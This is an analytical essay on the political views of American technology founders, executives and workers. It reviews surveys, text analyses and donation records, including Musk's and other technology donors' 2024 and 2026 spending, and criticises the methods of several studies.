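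Opposing all technology regulation also may not serve a founder's interest, because rules that restrain Amazon or Google may help a start-up that competes with them. Fortune's *Majority of tech employees and potential founders say big tech needs more* (2020) reported on a survey by Index Ventures, a venture capital firm, in which most technology employees and would-be founders wanted more regulation of the largest companies. A partner at the firm said investors were moving away from consumer businesses because the incumbents seemed to leave too little room for a competitor. If some founders in 2017 wanted rules for the largest companies and others wanted no rules for themselves, the effects of their interests could partly cancel out in an average.

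### Unions and social programmes

In another experiment, the researchers asked about the influence of either private-sector or public-sector labour unions, chosen at random. Founders have more to lose from private-sector unions, which could organise their own workers, than from public-sector ones such as teachers' unions. But nearly as many founders wanted less influence for public-sector unions (72 percent) as for private-sector unions (76 percent).

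Founders' dislike of unions therefore extends well beyond their own companies, but the experiment does not show where it came from. Someone who fears a union in her own company may come to sincerely dislike unions everywhere, so the belief could have grown out of self-interest. Founders also have some stake in public-sector unions, which affect taxes and schools.

Founders have less at stake in who runs programmes for the poor than in regulation. On average, they rated government-funded programmes 0.44 points higher on a five-point scale when the private sector ran them than when the government did. Ordinary Democrats preferred government-run programmes by 0.18 points, and Democratic donors by 1.29 points. The founders' answers fit a general preference for markets, because those who preferred privately run programmes also wanted the government to pay for them.

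Founders who identified as Democrats favoured private management by only 0.03 points, and they were no more doubtful than ordinary Democrats that the government runs social programmes well. Yet they opposed regulation more than other Democrats did. A general distrust of government may help explain the views of Republican and independent founders, but it doesn't seem to explain those of the Democratic majority.

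### The measured predispositions

Broockman and colleagues measured one predisposition for each of their four policy areas. For social issues, they measured authoritarianism by asking which qualities matter more in a child, such as obedience or self-reliance. They used two statements about whether Black Americans try hard enough and get what they deserve to measure racial resentment, which earlier research had linked to opposition to welfare spending. Cosmopolitanism, meaning openness to other countries and concern for their people, should accompany support for trade and immigration. For regulation, they measured admiration for entrepreneurs.

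| Average score, from 0 to 1 | Founders | Democratic donors | Democrats in the public | Republican donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low authoritarianism | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Low racial resentment | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Cosmopolitanism | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Admiration for entrepreneurs | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.62 |

Founders resemble Democratic donors on the first two predispositions and Republican donors on the last, which matches their mix of policy views. The cosmopolitanism scores are harder to interpret. The researchers asked whether people considered themselves citizens of the world, but also whether they held a passport, had been to Europe and had eaten sushi, so the scale partly measures wealth. This may be why Republican donors scored as high as founders despite being much less supportive of trade and immigration. After the researchers adjusted for education,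 gender, age and income, founders scored 0.21 higher than Republican donors.

The measure of admiration for entrepreneurs has a more serious problem, because it is a single question about whether entrepreneurs "get too much credit these days" compared with ordinary people who work hard. Founders are entrepreneurs, and most people would deny that they themselves get too much credit. The founders' answers may therefore reflect a good opinion of themselves rather than a lasting view of markets.

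Even if one accepts the measure, admiration for entrepreneurs explains only part of founders' opposition to regulation. Among the general public, moving from the lowest to the highest admiration goes with a 0.25 increase in opposition to regulation. Founders scored 0.25 higher on admiration than ordinary Democrats. If the same relationship holds for founders, this difference accounts for about a quarter of the gap between the two groups' views on regulation (0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.06 of 0.24). The true share could be larger, because one question is a crude measure of a predisposition. The theory explains more of the gap on social issues, where the same calculation for authoritarianism accounts for about half.

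The researchers also checked whether founders' views on regulation simply reflect their demographics and where they live. Adjusting for education, gender, age and income reduced the gap with ordinary Democrats from 0.24 to 0.20, and comparing people within the same postal code did not reduce it. Wealth doesn't explain the gap either, since millionaires in the general public were 0.20 more favourable to regulation than founders, and founders who were millionaires had the same average as founders overall.

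### Computer science and biology students

If founders' views come from predispositions that drew them to the industry, people who are likely to enter it should already hold similar views. To test this, the researchers gave the same questionnaire in March 2018 to undergraduates at Stanford, which produces more technology founders than any other American university. They emailed 325 computer science majors, of whom 158 replied, and about 150 biology majors, of whom 76 replied. The biology majors served as a comparison group.

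| Percentage who… | Founders | Computer science majors | Biology majors | Democrats with degrees (public) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chose "tax the wealthy, do not regulate tightly" | 60 | 57 | 39 | 34 |
| would exempt Uber from taxi rules | 70 | 61 | 42 | 37 |
| called florists' holiday prices fair | 96 | 94 | 81 | 48 |
| wanted weaker private-sector unions | 76 | 26 | 20 | 39 |

On the first three questions, computer science majors were much closer to founders than biology majors were. The students had not yet run companies, so experience as an employer cannot explain this. Broockman told Gelfand that the pattern appears before students have "thought about stock options". That is hard to believe of computer science majors at Stanford, and in the article the researchers more cautiously acknowledge that students may already have their future interests in mind. They reply that such students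 should also oppose taxes on the wealthy, since many of them will become wealthy, and that future interests would not explain the students' views on florists. The second reply is stronger, because a student loses no money by supporting a tax in a survey.

On the full regulation index, where higher scores mean more support for rules, biology majors averaged 0.62, computer science majors 0.54 and founders 0.40. The gap between the two groups of students is a little over a third of the gap between biology majors and founders. The rest must come from something that happens after students choose a major. Perhaps the students most hostile to regulation go on to start companies, or perhaps starting a company makes people more hostile to it. The founders were also about 42 on average, so they grew up in a different political time from the students.

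Founders and computer science majors differed most over unions, by 50 percentage points. The researchers suggest that students answer like other Democrats because they have had little direct experience of unions. But the difference also fits the view that being employers makes founders dislike unions. The student survey gives no sign that founders disagreed with Democrats about unions before their careers began.

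### Founders as employers

The experiments make it unlikely that founders oppose regulation only to protect the technology industry. They do much less to rule out the possibility that founders oppose it because of their interests and experience as employers. Founders hire people and set prices, which may influence their answers even when the questions are about florists, banks or public-sector unions. Testing this would require a comparison with people who run companies in other industries, which the 2017 survey did not include.

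Running a company can also change what a person sincerely believes. Someone who has spent months on permits and payroll rules may conclude that regulation does more harm than good, even for businesses in which she has no stake. This is consistent with the researchers' theory that an industry's leaders come to share predispositions partly through their work. The researchers write that they cannot definitively establish what causes what. Broockman told Gelfand he was sure that self-interest explained at least some of founders' views. The researchers had also planned an experiment on tax breaks, in which they expected founders to show some self-interest by favouring technology companies, but they did not report its result in the article or the appendix.

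Evidence from state legislatures suggests that business owners outside technology think about regulation in similar ways. *Political Entrepreneurs* (Chatterji, Guzman and colleagues, 2026) matched legislators' financial disclosures to the bills they sponsored in 26 states between 2009 and 2023. Legislators who owned and actively managed a firm were more likely than those with other business ties to sponsor bills that made it easier for new firms to enter a market, especially through deregulation. They were no more likely to sponsor pro-business bills in general, or bills that state Chambers of Commerce endorsed.

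This evidence comes from behaviour rather than survey answers. The behaviour does not look like simple self-interest, because established owners often benefit from rules that keep new competitors out, although deregulation can also lower costs for the legislator's own firm. The same legislators did not show a similar preference for antitrust bills or bills on access to capital, which can help new firms without removing any rules from existing ones.

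## Other surveys and studies of public statements

*A class for itself?* (Brockmann, Drews and Torpey, 2021) studied the 100 richest people in technology, as listed by Forbes in August 2017, who were together worth more than $1 trillion. The researchers asked all 100 for an interview but got only one, so they analysed what these people or their staff had already published.

The Forbes list represents the people whose politics make the news much better than the 2017 survey does. But only half of the 100 people on it were American, 17 were Chinese, and some had made their money in online gambling or manufacturing.

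| Text | Whose it was | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 49,790 tweets, collected in November 2018 and March 2019 | 30 of the 100, all with verified English-language accounts | The same number of tweets from a random sample of American Twitter users |
| Letters for the Giving Pledge, a promise to give away at least half of one's wealth | 17 of the 100 | Letters from other very rich signatories |
| Mission statements of charitable foundations | 60 foundations set up by people on the list | Older and younger technology entrepreneurs |

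### How the researchers scored the text

Brockmann and colleagues used a "bag of words" method, which counts words and ignores their order and context. They compiled lists of words related to merit and democracy from the Merriam-Webster thesaurus. The merit list includes "deserve" and "excellent", but also "great", "value", "plus" and "rate". The democracy list includes "self-government" and "protest", but also "popular", "conference" and "convention". A tweet that read "Great turnout at our developer conference" would count towards both merit and democracy, although it is about neither. For achievement, religion, money, power and emotion, the researchers used LIWC, a ready-made dictionary that psychologists often use.

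The billionaires used merit words in 9.3 percent of their tweets, compared with 4.6 percent for ordinary users. Brockmann and colleagues conclude that the technology elite has a more meritocratic view of the world, meaning roughly that it thinks rewards should follow talent and effort. But "new" and "great" were the two most common words in the billionaires' tweets, so some of the gap probably comes from enthusiasm about products. The researchers also checked the result with LIWC's list of achievement words, and the billionaires again used about twice as many (19,431 against 9,439). This makes it less likely that the result comes from the thesaurus used to choose the merit words. The main problem remains that a chief executive can use such words to congratulate a team on a launch without expressing any opinion about who deserves to be rich.

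The evidence on mission is more limited, and the researchers describe it inconsistently. In the abstract, they write that technology billionaires often promise to "make the world a better place" but do not differ from other extremely wealthy people in this. In the discussion, they write that the technology signatories of the Giving Pledge had a more expansive and positive vision than the others. The technology letters did contain more positive words relative to their length, and about half as many religious words, but there were only 17 such letters.

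The foundations' statements varied with the founders' generation. The most frequent word was "research" among founders from the hardware era, "school" among those who made their money in software, and "can" among the internet generation. Neither "government" nor "state" was among the 50 most common words, even though the foundations mostly wrote about education and research, which governments largely fund. This is weak support for the 2017 finding that founders liked private management of social programmes, because a foundation describing its own grants has little reason to mention the government, and the researchers did not compare these statements with those of foundations outside technology.

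### Money and democracy

The claim that attracted the most interest concerns democracy. Brockmann and colleagues measured how often words about power, money and democracy occurred in the same tweets. A correlation of 1 would mean that two kinds of words always rise and fall together, and a correlation of 0 would mean that they are unrelated.

| Correlation between words about… | Technology billionaires | American Twitter users |
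|---|---|---|
| power and money | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| power and democracy | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| money and democracy | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The researchers argue that if power goes with both money and democracy, then money should go with democracy. They say ordinary users see this connection, while the billionaires contradict themselves by denying it.

That argument fails for two reasons. First, two topics that each correlate with a third need not correlate with each other. If the two known correlations are *a* and *b*, the remaining one can lie anywhere within *ab* ± √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)). The billionaires' figures of 0.21 and 0.11 allow a range from about −0.95 to +0.99. If power were the only link between money and democracy, their correlation would be 0.21 × 0.11, or about 0.02, which is close to what the researchers found. Second, people who do not mention money and democracy in the same tweet have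 not denied that the two are connected. Ordinary users barely connect them either, since a correlation of 0.05 accounts for a quarter of one percent of the variation.

### Whether managed text reveals belief

Brockmann and colleagues acknowledge that public relations staff may run some of the Twitter accounts. They reply that they repeated the analysis with Giving Pledge signatories from outside technology, who can afford the same help, and still found systematic differences. They also presume that hired writers express their clients' views.

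The first reply addresses the possibility that all rich people's accounts sound alike. But a software billionaire's staff write for engineers and customers, and a property developer's staff write for a different audience, so the accounts could differ even if their owners agreed about everything. The second reply is probably right that a billionaire would stop his staff from publishing something he hated, but he may have no strong feelings about most of what they publish. These statements are therefore decent evidence of how someone wants to appear, and evidence of belief mainly when the person is likely to lose something by making them.

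The researchers also trained computer programs to tell the two groups' tweets apart, which they did correctly about 80 percent of the time. Brockmann and colleagues take this as a sign that the technology elite is a "class for itself", Karl Marx's term for a class that is aware of itself as a class. But merit, money, democracy and the other measured topics together explained only 5 percent of the difference between the groups. The programs must have relied mostly on other vocabulary, probably including company names such as Tesla and Airbnb. The researchers also split the tweets at random into training and test sets, so tweets from the same account could appear in both, and the programs could learn to recognise particular accounts by their habits.

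None of this text was scored for views on taxes, regulation or political parties, and all of it predates the turn towards Trump.

### Technology workers

Technology employees are much easier to survey than billionaires. For *The high-tech elite?* (2025), Gilad Be'ery and Dmitry Epstein of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem combined data from 2012 to 2020 from the European Social Survey, which questions representative samples of people across Europe. They identified technology workers by occupation and separated developers, who design and build systems, from people who maintain them, such as IT support staff.

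The survey measures basic values on two axes defined by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. The first contrasts openness to change with conservation, meaning attachment to tradition and security. The second contrasts self-transcendence, or concern for others, with self-enhancement, or concern for one's own success. Technology workers as a whole leaned towards openness, individualism and universalism, which is concern for people outside one's own group. Developers accounted for most of what set technology workers apart, since the others held much the same values as managers and professionals in other industries.

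In an early version of the analysis in *The High-Tech Elite?*, Be'ery and Epstein (2023) found that technology workers cared more than the general population about outsiders but less about the people close to them. In other elite occupations, the two kinds of concern rose or fell together. The analysis adjusted for country and survey year, so a surplus of programmers in liberal countries could not produce the result. Similarly, many of the founders in the 2017 survey put living standards overseas ahead of American jobs.

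When Be'ery and Epstein also adjusted for age, gender, education and income, the link between occupation and values weakened. The Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *What Values Drive the Architects of Our Digital Future?* (2025) notes that the industry employs many young, well-educated and affluent men. Some of what looks like a technology worldview may therefore reflect the workforce's demographics.

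Values such as openness to change also leave many political questions open, such as whether a person wants high or low taxes. *Let this sink in*, by Be'ery, Epstein and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, therefore examined policy opinions and trust in institutions. It found that the cultural liberalism of American technology workers recurs in other countries, but that their economic and anti-establishment views do not. The American workers seem unusual at home too. Niels Selling, a political scientist, and a colleague compared them with employees in every other sector, and Selling said in the Institute for Futures Studies' *Unique values among workers in tech* that only people in arts and entertainment were more liberal. European programmers' views on economic questions are therefore weak evidence of what American programmers think, and weaker evidence of what American founders think.

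### The polls of 2024

In mid-July 2024, within days of Musk and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz endorsing Trump, the technology news site The Information polled its readers. Of 2,487 respondents, 59 percent planned to vote for Joe Biden, 27 percent for Trump and about 10 percent for Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Later that month, after Biden had withdrawn, readers favoured Kamala Harris over Trump by 76 to 19 percent. The Information also ran polls on policy that year. In August, a majority said five of the biggest technology companies compete unfairly, and there was support for tougher government policies towards them. In October, most respondents opposed breaking up Google.

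These results suggest that not everyone in the industry had followed Musk. They don't measure how the industry was divided, because the respondents were readers of the site who chose to answer. Its readers may include lawyers, bankers and journalists as well as founders.

A large sample does not correct for self-selection. A random sample of 2,487 people would have a margin of error of about two percentage points. But if readers were evenly split and Biden supporters were twice as likely to respond, the poll would show Biden ahead by 67 to 33 percent, and more responses would only bring the result closer to that wrong figure. By contrast, James's *Entrepreneur Asked Readers Which Candidate Is Better For Small Business* reports that Trump led by a wide margin that summer in social media polls of *Entrepreneur* magazine's readers, another self-selected group.

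The signatories of VCs for Kamala, a pledge that began on July 31, 2024, are an even more selective sample, since only Harris supporters would sign it. By late August there were 830 of them, and their firms managed $300 billion. Leslie Feinzaig, the investor who started the pledge, wrote in Fortune (2024) that she now believed it represented most of the industry. The signatures show that several hundred investors were willing to support Harris publicly. Estimating whether most investors supported her would require knowing how many saw the pledge and declined to sign, and why.

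The organisers also surveyed the signatories. *The VCs for Kamala Survey* (Snyder, 2024) reported that 96 percent of respondents felt aligned with Harris's views, as one would expect of people who had pledged to support her. Only 225 of the roughly 800 signatories answered, according to Reuters' *Silicon Valley backers want Harris to prioritize abortion rights, pro-tech policies* (2024). Of those who gave a party affiliation, 70 percent were Democrats.

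The answers are more useful for showing how pro-Harris investors disagreed with one another. Eighty-one percent wanted higher taxes on large estates, but only 43.5 percent wanted the government to tax carried interest, the share of a fund's profits that its managers keep, as ordinary income instead of at the lower rate for capital gains. That lower rate is the investors' own main tax advantage, whereas the 2017 survey had asked founders about income taxes, which many of them could support at little cost to themselves.

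Snyder also treats the 83.5 percent who opposed non-compete agreements as proof that investors support a pro-labour policy. These agreements stop employees from leaving to join or start a rival company. Banning them helps workers, but it also helps investors who need experienced people for new companies, so opposing them is weak evidence of investors' views on unions or firing.

### No one has repeated the 2017 survey

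The 2017 survey has had no follow-up, and no other survey from 2024 to 2026 appears to have drawn a random sample of technology founders or venture capitalists, so it is unknown whether founders' opinions have changed since 2017. Malhotra went on to study small business owners. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business's *A Closer Look at Small Business Owners Reveals Their Political Preferences*, he and his colleagues found them through records of federal pandemic loans. Among owners who employed other people, the Republican share of the vote was almost 18 points higher than among people without a business of their own. He had expected personality to explain the difference, but owners' views on regulation explained it better. This makes it more plausible that running a company, in any industry, contributes to founders' dislike of regulation.

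The most comparable later data on founders come from voter registration. Kovács and Sels (2025), in *Political alignment in entrepreneurial teams*, matched founders of American companies on Crunchbase, the database used for the 2017 survey, to voter files from July 2023. Of the 2,292 founders in their final sample, 67 percent were Democrats and 33 percent Republicans. In the 2017 survey, Democrats made up 81 percent of the founders who identified with either party.

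The 14-point difference does not measure a shift, because registering with a party years ago is different from telling a researcher that one identifies with it. Kovács and Sels were studying how co-founders choose each other, so they kept only companies that had at least two founders, all registered as Democrats or Republicans. They could match only 30 percent of founders with confidence, and the companies all dated from 2015 or later. They also dropped companies whose founders had changed party, although those founders are the most relevant to a rightward shift. About 8 percent of founders had switched since 2015, but that figure combines moves in both directions and covers a period that ended a year before the prominent endorsements of Trump.

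### What a repeat would need

A repeat should start from the same 2013 Crunchbase list and use the same sampling rules. It would also need a second sample from the current database, because the population has changed so much. Kovács and Sels counted about 150,000 founders of American companies started between 2015 and 2023. If Democratic support were lower in the new sample but not in the old one, that would mean younger founders have different politics and older ones have not moved.

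The questions should keep their original wording, even the dated ones about Uber and drones. Founders could have changed parties without changing their views on redistribution or regulation, and researchers could detect that only by repeating the original questions. Donors and the general public would also have to answer them again, because the gap between founders and Democrats would widen if Democrats moved left while founders' regulation score stayed at 0.40. Business owners from other industries, who were missing in 2017, could be found through the same loan records that Malhotra used.

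The most valuable part would be a panel, made by surveying the original 603 American respondents again. Suppose 300 reply, and 8 percent of them have stopped voting Democratic while 2 percent have started. The net loss is 6 points, with a margin of error of about 3.5, so the researchers could be fairly sure the decline was real. With two separate random samples of 300, the margin would be about 7 points, and the same decline could be due to chance. The panel depends on whether Broockman and colleagues recorded who gave which answers, and on whether founders who have since turned against liberal institutions would reply to another email from Stanford. Voter registration records would provide a partial check, since they include people who ignore questionnaires.

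A study of this type is under way for employees. *How Do Tech-Workers' Values and Politics Evolve?*, by Be'ery, Epstein and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, describes a plan to follow the same Germans from before university into their working lives. By comparing each person's answers over time, the researchers hope to learn whether the industry attracts people with certain values or instils them. The 2017 researchers could only guess at this from their comparison of students and founders.

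New questions would have to cover the issues that have come up since 2017. Researchers could ask whether the government should require safety tests before a company releases a powerful AI model, and whether platforms should remove false claims. They should also ask about taxes on capital gains and wealth. The 2017 survey asked only about the overall level of immigration, but one signatory of the Harris pledge wanted more skilled immigrants and less illegal immigration, so skilled and illegal immigration need separate questions. Answers to the new questions could show where founders stand now relative to Democrats and Republicans. Without 2017 answers for comparison, however, they could not test Malhotra's conjecture that the industry moved right on lockdowns, racial equity and speech.

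## Donation and voting records, counted by person and by dollar

In a hypothetical group of 100 executives who are political donors, 70 give $2,000 each to Democrats, 29 give $2,000 each to Republicans, and one gives $10 million to Republicans. Democrats have 70 percent of the donors but only about 1.4 percent of the money.

Counting people better shows which party executives prefer, while counting dollars better shows which party gains from their wealth. Neither count shows whether anyone changed sides, because an executive who gave Republicans $10 million may always have been a Republican.

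### Directors and executives of large companies

*The Political Transformation of Corporate America, 2001–2022* (Steel, 2025) provides the most comprehensive count by person. For each year, Steel linked the directors and executives of the 4,000 American companies with the highest revenue to the donation records that Bonica had assembled. Of the 296,471 people, 97,469 had given to a campaign, and these donors worked at 9,005 different companies.

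In 2001 the average donor in this group had a CFscore of 0.29, modestly to the right. By 2022 the average was −0.05, close to the centre. According to a later summary by Steel, about half of the donors were conservatives in 2001, and moderates and liberals each made up about a quarter. By 2022, 35 percent were conservatives, 20 percent moderates and 45 percent liberals.

Technology executives moved considerably to the left over this period, while energy executives remained largely conservative. But the growth of the technology industry explains little of the overall change. Steel estimated that if the mix of industries had stayed as it was in 2001, the shift in the average by 2022 would have differed by only about 3 percent.

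Chief executives were the most conservative group throughout, and most were still conservative in 2022. Senior managers were the most liberal. The difference could mean that promotion makes people more conservative, or that more conservative people get promoted. Steel compared the same people's politics in different jobs and found almost no change.

That result is only weak evidence about whether running a company turned technology founders against regulation, because most people in Steel's sample joined large companies instead of starting their own. An executive could also become hostile to regulation but keep giving to the same Democrats, and so keep the same CFscore.

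Steel calculated, however, that the average dollar from these directors and executives went to the right of centre throughout. Around 2012 it went further right than it had at the start of the century, although the average donor was moving left. The timing suggests that super PACs, which began in 2010, played a part.

The views of the majority who give less can still affect what companies do. Steel checked which large companies had signed the Human Rights Campaign's public statement against state laws the group considered hostile to gay and transgender people. About 60 percent of the companies with the most liberal leaders had signed, compared with almost none of those with the most conservative leaders. This may be partly because liberal executives choose to work for companies that already take such positions. Steel tried to correct for that by using the politics of other companies in the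 same industry, and still found a large effect. But the correction fails if companies sign because their competitors did.

### Turnover and conversion

A group's politics can change because its members change their minds (conversion) or because people with different views replace them (turnover). Most news coverage of Silicon Valley's move to the right describes conversion, such as Musk and Andreessen leaving the Democrats.

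An ordinary CFscore cannot detect conversion, because each donor gets a single score based on all their donations. Suppose an investor gave $10,000 to candidates at −1 before 2016 and $10,000 to candidates at +1 afterwards. Her score is 0, so researchers who use it will record her as a moderate in both 2010 and 2024, although she was never one. When scores are fixed, a group's average can change only when people join or leave, so a study that used only these scores would attribute every change to turnover, even if donors had changed their views.

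Steel avoided this problem by estimating a second set of scores that can change with each election. He then fitted a simple model:

score of person *i* in year *t* = *αᵢ* + *γₜ* + error

Here *αᵢ* is the person's own lasting position, and *γₜ* is a shift that everyone shares in that year. Between 2001 and 2022, the model's average for the people who held the jobs moved 0.36 points to the left. Steel then recalculated the 2022 average as if the jobs were held by the same mix of people as in 2001, and it moved only 0.05 points. The remaining 0.31 points, or 86 percent of the change, came from turnover.

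The companies database added more senior managers in the early years of the study, which could have exaggerated turnover because senior managers are relatively liberal. But its coverage of directors was stable, and the figure for directors alone was 84 percent.

The model measures only net conversion, however. If 1,000 executives moved left and 1,000 moved right by the same amount, it would estimate a shared yearly shift of zero. The result rules out a large common shift among executives, but some may still have moved sharply in opposite directions.

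Steel also examined why the newcomers were more liberal. The higher share of women among them accounts for about 16 percent of the shift, and the higher share of people of colour accounts for about 8 percent. Another 18 percent came from executives who had made their first donations in more liberal places. About half of the shift remained unexplained. The figure for women may not reflect cause and effect. A California law required companies to put more women on their boards, but those boards did not become more liberal, apparently because some liberal men left as the women joined.

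Short (2024), in *Political contributions by American inventors*, matched patents to donation records and found 30,603 inventors who had given to campaigns between 1980 and 2014. Democrats gained ground among them, but their gains were increasingly concentrated in a few regions. Inventors in computing gave mostly to Democrats, while those in agriculture and resource extraction gave mostly to Republicans. Democratic inventors were about as liberal as other Democratic donors of the same gender who worked at the same company and lived in the same congressional district. Being an inventor therefore seems to have had little effect on their politics beyond that of where they lived and worked.

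### Why the averages did not turn right by 2024

Steel's original data end in 2022, before the prominent endorsements of Trump. When Steel extended the analysis through 2024, the move to the left had levelled off but not reversed. Both kinds of score gave this result, so it does not depend on the flaw in fixed scores.

This is good evidence against a general move to the right among American business leaders, but weak evidence about a small group of technology leaders, because a few people barely affect an average of thousands. If 30 technology leaders in a sample of 30,000 donors all moved from −1 to +1, the average would rise by 0.002, compared with the leftward shift of 0.34 between 2001 and 2022. Venture capitalists, who made up most of Trump's prominent supporters in Silicon Valley, would also be largely missing from Steel's data. Their own firms are too small to be among the 4,000 with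 the highest revenue, so they would appear mainly when they sat on a large company's board.

By contrast, *The Political Polarization of Corporate America* (Fos, Kempf and Tsoutsoura, 2023) used voter registrations and found that the Republican share of top executives at large listed companies rose between 2008 and 2020. According to Steel, the data cover the top five executives at 941 companies in nine states. His own sample includes only donors and extends much further down the ranks, where people are more liberal. These differences probably explain part of the disagreement, but perhaps not all of it, because Steel found that even chief executives had moved left.

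Fos and colleagues also found that executives whose party differed from that of most of their team were more likely to leave. If this happens in technology companies too, a company's leadership could become more Republican without any executive changing their mind.

### The 2024 election

In 2024 the richest donors favoured Republicans. Americans for Tax Fairness, a progressive advocacy group, found that the top 100 billionaire families sent about $1.84 billion, or 70 percent of their political money, to committees backing Republicans (Lake, 2026, *Billionaires are flooding the midterms with cash*). The seven largest individual donors all supported Republicans (NOTUS, *A New Generation of MAGA Megadonors Is Emerging*).

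Musk alone gave at least $290 million, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Said He’d Stop Political Spending*. If that figure is comparable with the one for billionaire families, the Republican share would still have been about 66 percent without him. But these families come from many industries, and some had supported Republicans for decades.

The Washington Post's analysis of donations by the 100 richest Americans is more relevant to technology. It found big swings within a few years. In a passage that FlowingData quoted, the Post describes many of the richest people in technology turning against the Biden administration and supporting Republicans in 2024. This is better evidence than Steel's averages that individuals changed their politics, because the Post studied a small group of prominent people whose earlier politics were well known.

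Benton's *Silicon Valley workers learn to worry about their politics* reported that employees at Meta, Alphabet and Apple gave overwhelmingly to Democratic candidates in 2024. The heads of all three companies attended Trump's inauguration in January 2025. A total for Meta or Google that combined employees with executives could lean either way, depending on whether it counted donors or dollars and whether a billionaire had made a large gift.

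Votes avoid two problems with donations, since each voter counts once and nobody can gain favour with a secret ballot. Santa Clara County, which covers most of Silicon Valley, swung 8 percentage points towards Trump in 2024 but still voted for Harris by 40 points. Riccardi noted that the swing matched California's. The county's move to the right therefore needs no explanation specific to technology.

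However, most voters in the county do not work in technology, so a moderate change among those who do might not show in the county's total. If technology workers made up a fifth of voters and swung 10 points further towards Trump than everyone else, the county's swing would be only 2 points larger than if they had swung by the same amount. The director of the county's Republican Party told Riccardi that the party had gained some new members but few from the technology industry. His remark is more believable because he had good reason to advertise such recruits.

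### The 2026 midterm elections

Billionaires gave far more in 2026 than in the previous midterms, and again mostly to Republicans. Welch (2026), in *Billionaires Buying Elections*, a report for the political arm of Americans for Tax Fairness, counted more than $1.7 billion from about 170 billionaire families by August 28. About $1.2 billion (69 percent) supported Republicans and $488 million (28 percent) supported Democrats. Of the families, 113 gave mostly to Republicans and 45 mostly to Democrats. Republicans led by about 2.5 to 1 in both dollars and families, so one or two very large gifts cannot explain their advantage among billionaires.

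The most complete count that separates out technology donors runs to October 14, almost three weeks before the election. In *Megadonantes de las Midterms 2026*, Zdun and Schleifer (2026) used federal filings to rank the 20 largest donors for The New York Times. These donors gave $1.954 billion. Those the newspaper classed as Republican gave $1.395 billion, those it classed as Democratic gave $431 million, and two cryptocurrency companies gave $128 million. Four of the 20 were technology donors. Two of the amounts below come from *'He basically gets to steer a political party'* (Rogelberg, 2026).

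| Technology donor | Amount (millions) | Party label |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | $445.6 | Republican |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | $116.4 | Republican |
| Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna | $50.0 | Republican |
| Reid Hoffman | $41.8 | Democratic |
| **Total with Musk** | **$653.8** | **94% from Republican donors** |
| **Total without Musk** | **$208.2** | **80% from Republican donors** |

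Musk gave more than two-thirds of the technology total. Without him, it falls from $653.8 million to $208.2 million, but most of the rest still came from Republican donors. The remaining 80 percent, however, comes from only two sources and describes only the industry's largest donors. The table would omit a technology executive who gave $5 million to Democrats, as well as 10,000 employees who gave $500 each.

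The party labels also overstate how much money went to the parties. The newspaper labelled donors Republican if they gave at least $10 million to Republican committees, even if they also gave to other causes. Andreessen and Horowitz, for example, each gave $12.5 million to a super PAC devoted to AI policy, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). But the Republican donors would still have given Republican committees more than Hoffman gave unless about three-quarters of their $166.4 million went to other causes.

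The result also depends on what counts as technology. Zdun and Schleifer put cryptocurrency donors in a separate group: Ripple and its co-founder Chris Larsen ($73.1 million), Coinbase ($55.3 million) and the Winklevoss twins ($53.2 million). Adding these donors and leaving out Musk raises the total to $389.8 million and lowers the share from Republican donors to 56 percent. Another 11 percent came from a Democratic donor, and the remaining third came from Ripple and Coinbase, which the newspaper assigned to neither party. In *Tech Influence Watch*, White tracks cryptocurrency and AI companies together with people connected to them, and her total for the 2026 elections is $526.6 million.

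Musk, the largest donor, gave most of his money after June, so an analysis of technology money that stopped then would have missed most of his contributions. Earlier in the campaign, Gizmodo ranked him third, behind Andreessen Horowitz and George Soros. He gave at least $90 million by the end of June, according to Lake, and at least another $276 million in the third quarter, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Three Megadonors Are Powering the GOP Spending Edge* (2026). The federal total of $445.6 million implies that he gave roughly $80 million more in the first two weeks of October.

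Some reports give a higher figure for Musk, $474 million. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *‘I’ve done enough’* that this total combines federal and state filings. In *Elon Musk went from ‘dark MAGA’ to ‘not MAGA’*, Sataua (2026) used about $445 million, which matches the federal count.

Democrats, however, led in money raised directly by candidates. By early November, Democratic candidates for Congress had raised $2.1 billion and Republicans $1.3 billion, according to USAFacts' *How much money are candidates raising for the 2026 midterm?*, and the ten candidates who had raised the most were all Democrats. The law caps gifts to candidates, so these totals depend much more on the number of donors than super PAC totals do. They are still only a rough guide to the number of donors, because candidates can also put in their own money.

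About $200 million of Musk's money went to races in Texas, but the Republican candidates for governor and the Senate both lost. Alex Keena, a political scientist, told Rogelberg that donations affect which issues a party talks about more than who wins. If he is right, Musk could have gained influence over Republican policy even though those candidates lost.

### Leaders and employees of AI companies

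Two of the four technology donors have important roles in frontier AI: Musk controls xAI, and Brockman co-founded OpenAI. Together with Anna Brockman, they gave $495.6 million, about three-quarters of the technology total. No leader of Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta gave enough to make the list.

The Brockmans' gifts are good evidence that one of OpenAI's leaders was willing to spend heavily on Republican causes, but they are little evidence of the views of the company's other leaders, and none of the views of the researchers who train its models. Spending by the companies' allies is also weak evidence of party preference. Lake reports that groups aligned with Anthropic and OpenAI took part in a $27 million fight over a single House seat in Manhattan, but that dispute was over AI rather than party.

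The best evidence on employees is the 2024 record for Meta and Alphabet, whose staff include the people who build Meta's AI models and those at Google DeepMind. These AI researchers are a small part of each company's workforce, so they could differ politically from their colleagues without changing the overall result. No one appears to have published a count of 2026 donations by party for the staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or xAI.

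Federal records could be used to tally AI researchers' political donations, but the tally would leave out many of the people who matter most. Foreign nationals without permanent residence may not donate, and they probably make up a larger share of AI researchers than of most American professions. The same rule excludes most of Google DeepMind's many employees in London, and some of its American employees may list only "Google" as their employer. Employees who give less than the reporting threshold would also be missing.

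### Undisclosed money, access and motives

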